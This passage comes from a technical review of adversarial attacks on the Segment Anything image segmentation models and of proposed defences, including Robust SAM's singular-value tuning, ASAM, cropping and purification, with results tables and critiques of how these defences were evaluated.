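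$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{IoU}\big(f'(x+\delta,P),R\big)\ \le\ \mathrm{IoU}\big(f'(x+\delta_{\text{old}},P),R\big)$$

The right side is the score with the old perturbation. The left side is the score under the worst perturbation the budget allows, and only this score measures what the defence guarantees. Nobody can compute it exactly, but an attacker can get closer to it by running PGD again with the defence in place, which is called an adaptive attack. The attacker uses the tuned weights if the defence is a tuned model, and crops the image during the attack if the defence crops it.

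Because of this inequality, testing a defence with the old perturbation can show that it fails, but not that it holds against the worst one. If the IoU is 0.1 with the old perturbation, it can't be higher with the worst one, but an IoU of 0.8 might still drop to 0.

A company could keep its tuned weights secret, so a test with old perturbations has some practical value. But attacks such as UMI-GRAT don't need those weights, so a fair test of a defence that keeps its weights secret should include such an attack.

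### An attack on points and boxes together

*Robust SAM*, presented at AAAI 2025, contains both an attack and a defence. The attack distorts only those channels of the image embedding that matter most for both clicks and boxes. (A channel is one of the 256 numbers at each position.)

To find these channels, the attacker sets one channel at a time to zero and measures how much the decoder's output changes, first with a click and then with a box. He lists the five most influential channels for each prompt and keeps those on both lists, $C$. The perturbation then has to turn the values in these channels into their negatives:

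$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i\in C}\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,-f_i(x)\big)$$

If a channel has the value 0.8 at some position on a dog, the target there is −0.8. The other channels, at least 251 of them, can change or stay as they are.

The table gives the share of SA-1B images, in percent, on which the masks for the click and the box both fell below an overlap of 0.5 after 20 steps:

| Attack | Victim | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
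|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made with points | SAM | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Made with boxes | SAM | 14.2 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Cross-prompt | SAM | 20.4 | 36.2 | 75.6 |
| Cross-prompt | SAM 2 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 36.9 |

The attack made with point prompts almost never spoiled both masks, which fits DarkSAM's finding that box prompts protect well against such perturbations. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the cross-prompt attack beat the one made with box prompts by less than 3 points on SA-1B. It had a large advantage only at 16/255, the budget the paper uses to test its defence.

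### Tuning 512 numbers

*Robust SAM* retrains part of SAM on attacked images (adversarial training). Retraining the whole model this way takes a lot of computation and can erase what it learned from SA-1B, so *Robust SAM* changes only the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder and tightly restricts how they can change. These layers hold about 600,000 of SAM-B's 94 million parameters.

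Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the weights $W$ of a layer as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_{i} p_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part detects one pattern $v_i$ in the layer's input and writes another pattern $u_i$ into the layer's output, with a strength set by the singular value $p_i$. The defence freezes the patterns and trains only the singular values, 512 numbers in total, so tuning can strengthen or weaken existing patterns but can't add new ones.

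Each training image is an attacked photograph from VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, and has one annotated object. The loss is the mean squared error between SAM's output and a target that is positive on the annotated object. The table gives mIoU, in percent, with the annotated masks before and after tuning. *Robust SAM* reports no scores for unattacked DAVIS images.

| Dataset | Clean, points | Clean, boxes | Attack made with points | Attack made with boxes | Cross-prompt attack |
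|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 53.5 → 71.3 | 87.1 → 80.9 | 29.5 → 50.8 | 16.9 → 39.5 | 6.4 → 35.0 |
| COCO | 38.1 → 54.8 | 78.8 → 64.2 | 26.9 → 47.1 | 11.7 → 37.2 | 5.9 → 29.6 |
| SA-1B | 32.0 → 28.7 | 94.0 → 74.0 | 23.7 → 52.2 | 17.2 → 41.5 | 8.1 → 36.0 |
| DAVIS | – | – | 30.1 → 52.7 | 18.3 → 40.2 | 7.5 → 37.9 |

Tuning raised every score under attack by 20 to 30 points, including on datasets not used for tuning, but scores under the cross-prompt attack were still below 40% on every dataset. Tuning also has a drawback for people who draw boxes, because it lowered the score with box prompts on clean SA-1B images by 20 points.

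The clean scores for clicks rose by about 17 points on VOC and COCO, probably because tuning on whole annotated objects taught SAM to return the person when a user clicks on the shirt. This change has little to do with resisting attacks, but it may account for some of the improvement under attack on these two datasets. It can't explain the gains on SA-1B, where the attacked scores rose by 24 to 28 points even though both clean scores fell.

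The paper also tuned SAM on the attacked VOC images with four other recipes. On SA-1B they compare as follows:

| Recipe | Parameters trained | Clean, points | Clean, boxes | Cross-prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 32.0 | 94.0 | 8.1 |
| MedSAM | 93.7 million | 3.9 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| SAM-Adapter | 351,500 | 13.1 | 49.4 | 16.9 |
| SAM-LoRA | 144,000 | 15.6 | 58.0 | 31.9 |
| SAM-COBOT | 1,300 | 19.7 | 59.4 | 34.8 |
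| Singular values only | 512 | 28.7 | 74.0 | 36.0 |

The fewer parameters a recipe trained, the better it did in every column. The paper concludes that the choice of parameters matters and their number doesn't, but the recipes differ in both, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Training all 600,000 weights in the same convolutional layers would separate them.

Oddly, MedSAM did better on attacked images than on clean ones with either prompt. It may have come to depend on the perturbations it was tuned on, or the clean and attacked tests may use different images. It is therefore safer to read the clean and attacked columns separately than to subtract one from the other.

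*Robust SAM* describes no attack recomputed on the tuned model, so its attacked scores are upper limits. There is reason to expect a recomputed attack to lower them noticeably. Suppose a layer responds to two patterns with singular values of 5 and 3, and the attacker can add one unit of either. The attacker picks the first and moves the output by 5. If tuning cuts the first value to 1, the old perturbation moves the output by only 1, but a new one aimed at the second pattern moves it by 3. Tuning has then reduced the strongest attack's effect by 2, half the reduction measured with the old perturbation. In the tuned SAM, the attacker can also still exploit the whole transformer, which tuning leaves unchanged.

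### ASAM's natural-looking images

In *ASAM*, Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) used "adversarial tuning" to try to make SAM more accurate on ordinary images, not to defend it against attacks. They reasoned that SAM would learn more from realistic images that are hard for it than from images with pixel noise, because real photographs don't contain such noise.

They make these images with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from random noise. First they run it backwards on a photograph from SA-1B to find the noise, $z$, that would produce that photograph. Then they look for a small change to the noise that makes SAM's mask worse:

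$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{SAM}(\Omega(z+\delta),P),\,R\big)$$

Here $\Omega$ turns noise into a picture, and $\kappa=0.02$. The limit $\kappa$ applies to the noise rather than the pixels, so it isn't comparable with a pixel budget such as 8/255. A second network, ControlNet, keeps each object to the outline in its SA-1B mask so that the mask still fits the new picture.

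Li and colleagues tuned SAM-B on adversarial images made from 1% of SA-1B. They changed only the decoder's learned output tokens, about 0.001% of the parameters. With box prompts, the average mIoU across 14 datasets rose from 76.2% to 77.6%, with gains of 0.2 to 3.9 points on every dataset. Versions that left out the search for harder noise, the outline control, or both scored between 54% and 69%, well below the untuned model.

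All of these scores are for clean images. Li and colleagues report no test against small-budget perturbations, adaptive or otherwise, so their results don't show that ASAM resists them. Its design also gives little reason to expect that it would, because tuning leaves the image encoder unchanged. An attack that distorts SAM-B's embedding therefore produces the same distorted embedding in ASAM.

Ordinary adversarial training can lower SAM's score on clean images. For comparison, Li and colleagues also tuned SAM on PGD images, and its average clean score fell from 76.2% to 55.1%. On COCO it lost 19 points, compared with 15 for the singular-value method of *Robust SAM*. They don't report how much robustness the PGD-tuned model gained.

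Other projects that describe SAM as "robust" mean robust to ordinary image degradation. In *GaRA-SAM*, Lee, Gwon and colleagues (2025) add small adapters that respond to the kind of corruption in each image. They report beating the previous best IoU by up to 21.3 points on ACDC, a set of real degraded images (not the heart scan dataset of the same name). This robustness is useful for a robot in bad weather, but it doesn't by itself carry over to attacks. The original SAM-H, for example, tolerates mild random noise well but not PGD.

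### Cropping and uploading

The other approach leaves SAM as it is and changes the image. SAM's code includes a slower automatic mode that segments several crops of an image separately and combines the masks. Croce and Hein tried this mode on images altered by their attack on the embedding. In some of them, the slower mode still found several objects, especially small ones, where the standard mode found almost nothing.

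Croce and Hein suspect that every pixel of the perturbation contributes to the distortion, so the part that falls within a single crop does less harm. SAM also enlarges each crop to its fixed input size, which stretches the perturbation to a scale the attacker didn't plan for. When Croce and Hein used random crops in most steps of the attack, the new perturbations damaged the masks generated from multiple crops more than the old ones had.

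Cropping is the only defence of SAM discussed here whose testers also tried an attack adapted to it. But the evidence consists of example pictures, without scores for either attack. The pictures show that cropping can save some masks from an attacker who didn't expect it, but not what share of masks survives or how much of that protection the adapted attack removes.

Meta's online demo provides even weaker evidence. Only some clicks on the hand-picked T-RA images returned damaged masks, and *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* explains that the web interface made a measured test impractical. If five of ten random clicks had failed to trigger the attack, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from 19% to 81%, and hand-picked images can't support even an estimate that imprecise.

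Some masks in the demo may have survived the attack without any defence. Shen, Li and Wang don't identify the model behind the demo, but on SAM-H, T-RA left an average overlap of 9% with no image processing, so some masks should survive anyway. Image processing by the website, such as compression, is still a reasonable guess at the cause. Running the same clicks on a local copy of SAM-H, with and without compression, would be an easy way to test it.

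Research on image classifiers has gone further with purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) explains that weak noise leaves the perturbation in place, while strong noise destroys the content. This could be a bigger problem for SAM than for a classifier, because slightly redrawing a dog may move its outline even if it is still recognizable as a dog.

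One reason to prefer purification to adversarial training is that adversarial training often struggles against attacks that the model didn't see in training, according to *Divide and Conquer*. *TARO* (2026) raises a similar concern about purifiers that learn from generated attacks, so its own method doesn't use them. Both papers test their defences against adaptive attacks. Work on SAM should do the same, but a limited search found no such test of purification on SAM.

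### SAM 2 and SAM 3

In October 2025, *Vanish into Thin Air* noted that nobody had built an adversarial defence for SAM 2, so it tested two general measures against its universal perturbation: pruning, which removes some of the model's weights, and corrupting the image with simulated splashes or changed colour saturation. As either measure grew stronger, the score on clean images fell and the score on attacked images hardly moved.

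Zhou and colleagues repeated both tests on SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 in September 2026, with AdvPCS as the attack. At the strongest corruption, the clean mIoU fell from about 70% to 40%, while the attacked mIoU stayed below 15%. Removing 60% of the weights reduced the clean mIoU to below 5% and left the attacked mIoU near zero. The gap between the clean and attacked scores narrowed in both tests only because the defence degraded the clean masks.

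These defences already fail against perturbations that weren't designed to beat them, so no adaptive attack is needed to confirm the failures. But the failures are little evidence about how better processing would perform. Compression, smoothing or purification would at least target small pixel changes, whereas splashes and colour changes make an image harder to segment without targeting them.

*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* reports limited recovery from three other measures: combining the results of several prompts, lightly retraining the part of SAM 3 that makes the final predictions, and filtering results across video frames. It makes sense that combining prompts helps little, because asking for a "puppy" as well as a "dog" doesn't repair the image features that both requests use. Repairing them would probably mean retraining the image encoder on perturbed images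 and recomputing the attacks as it learns. A limited search found no published attempt at this for SAM 2 or SAM 3.
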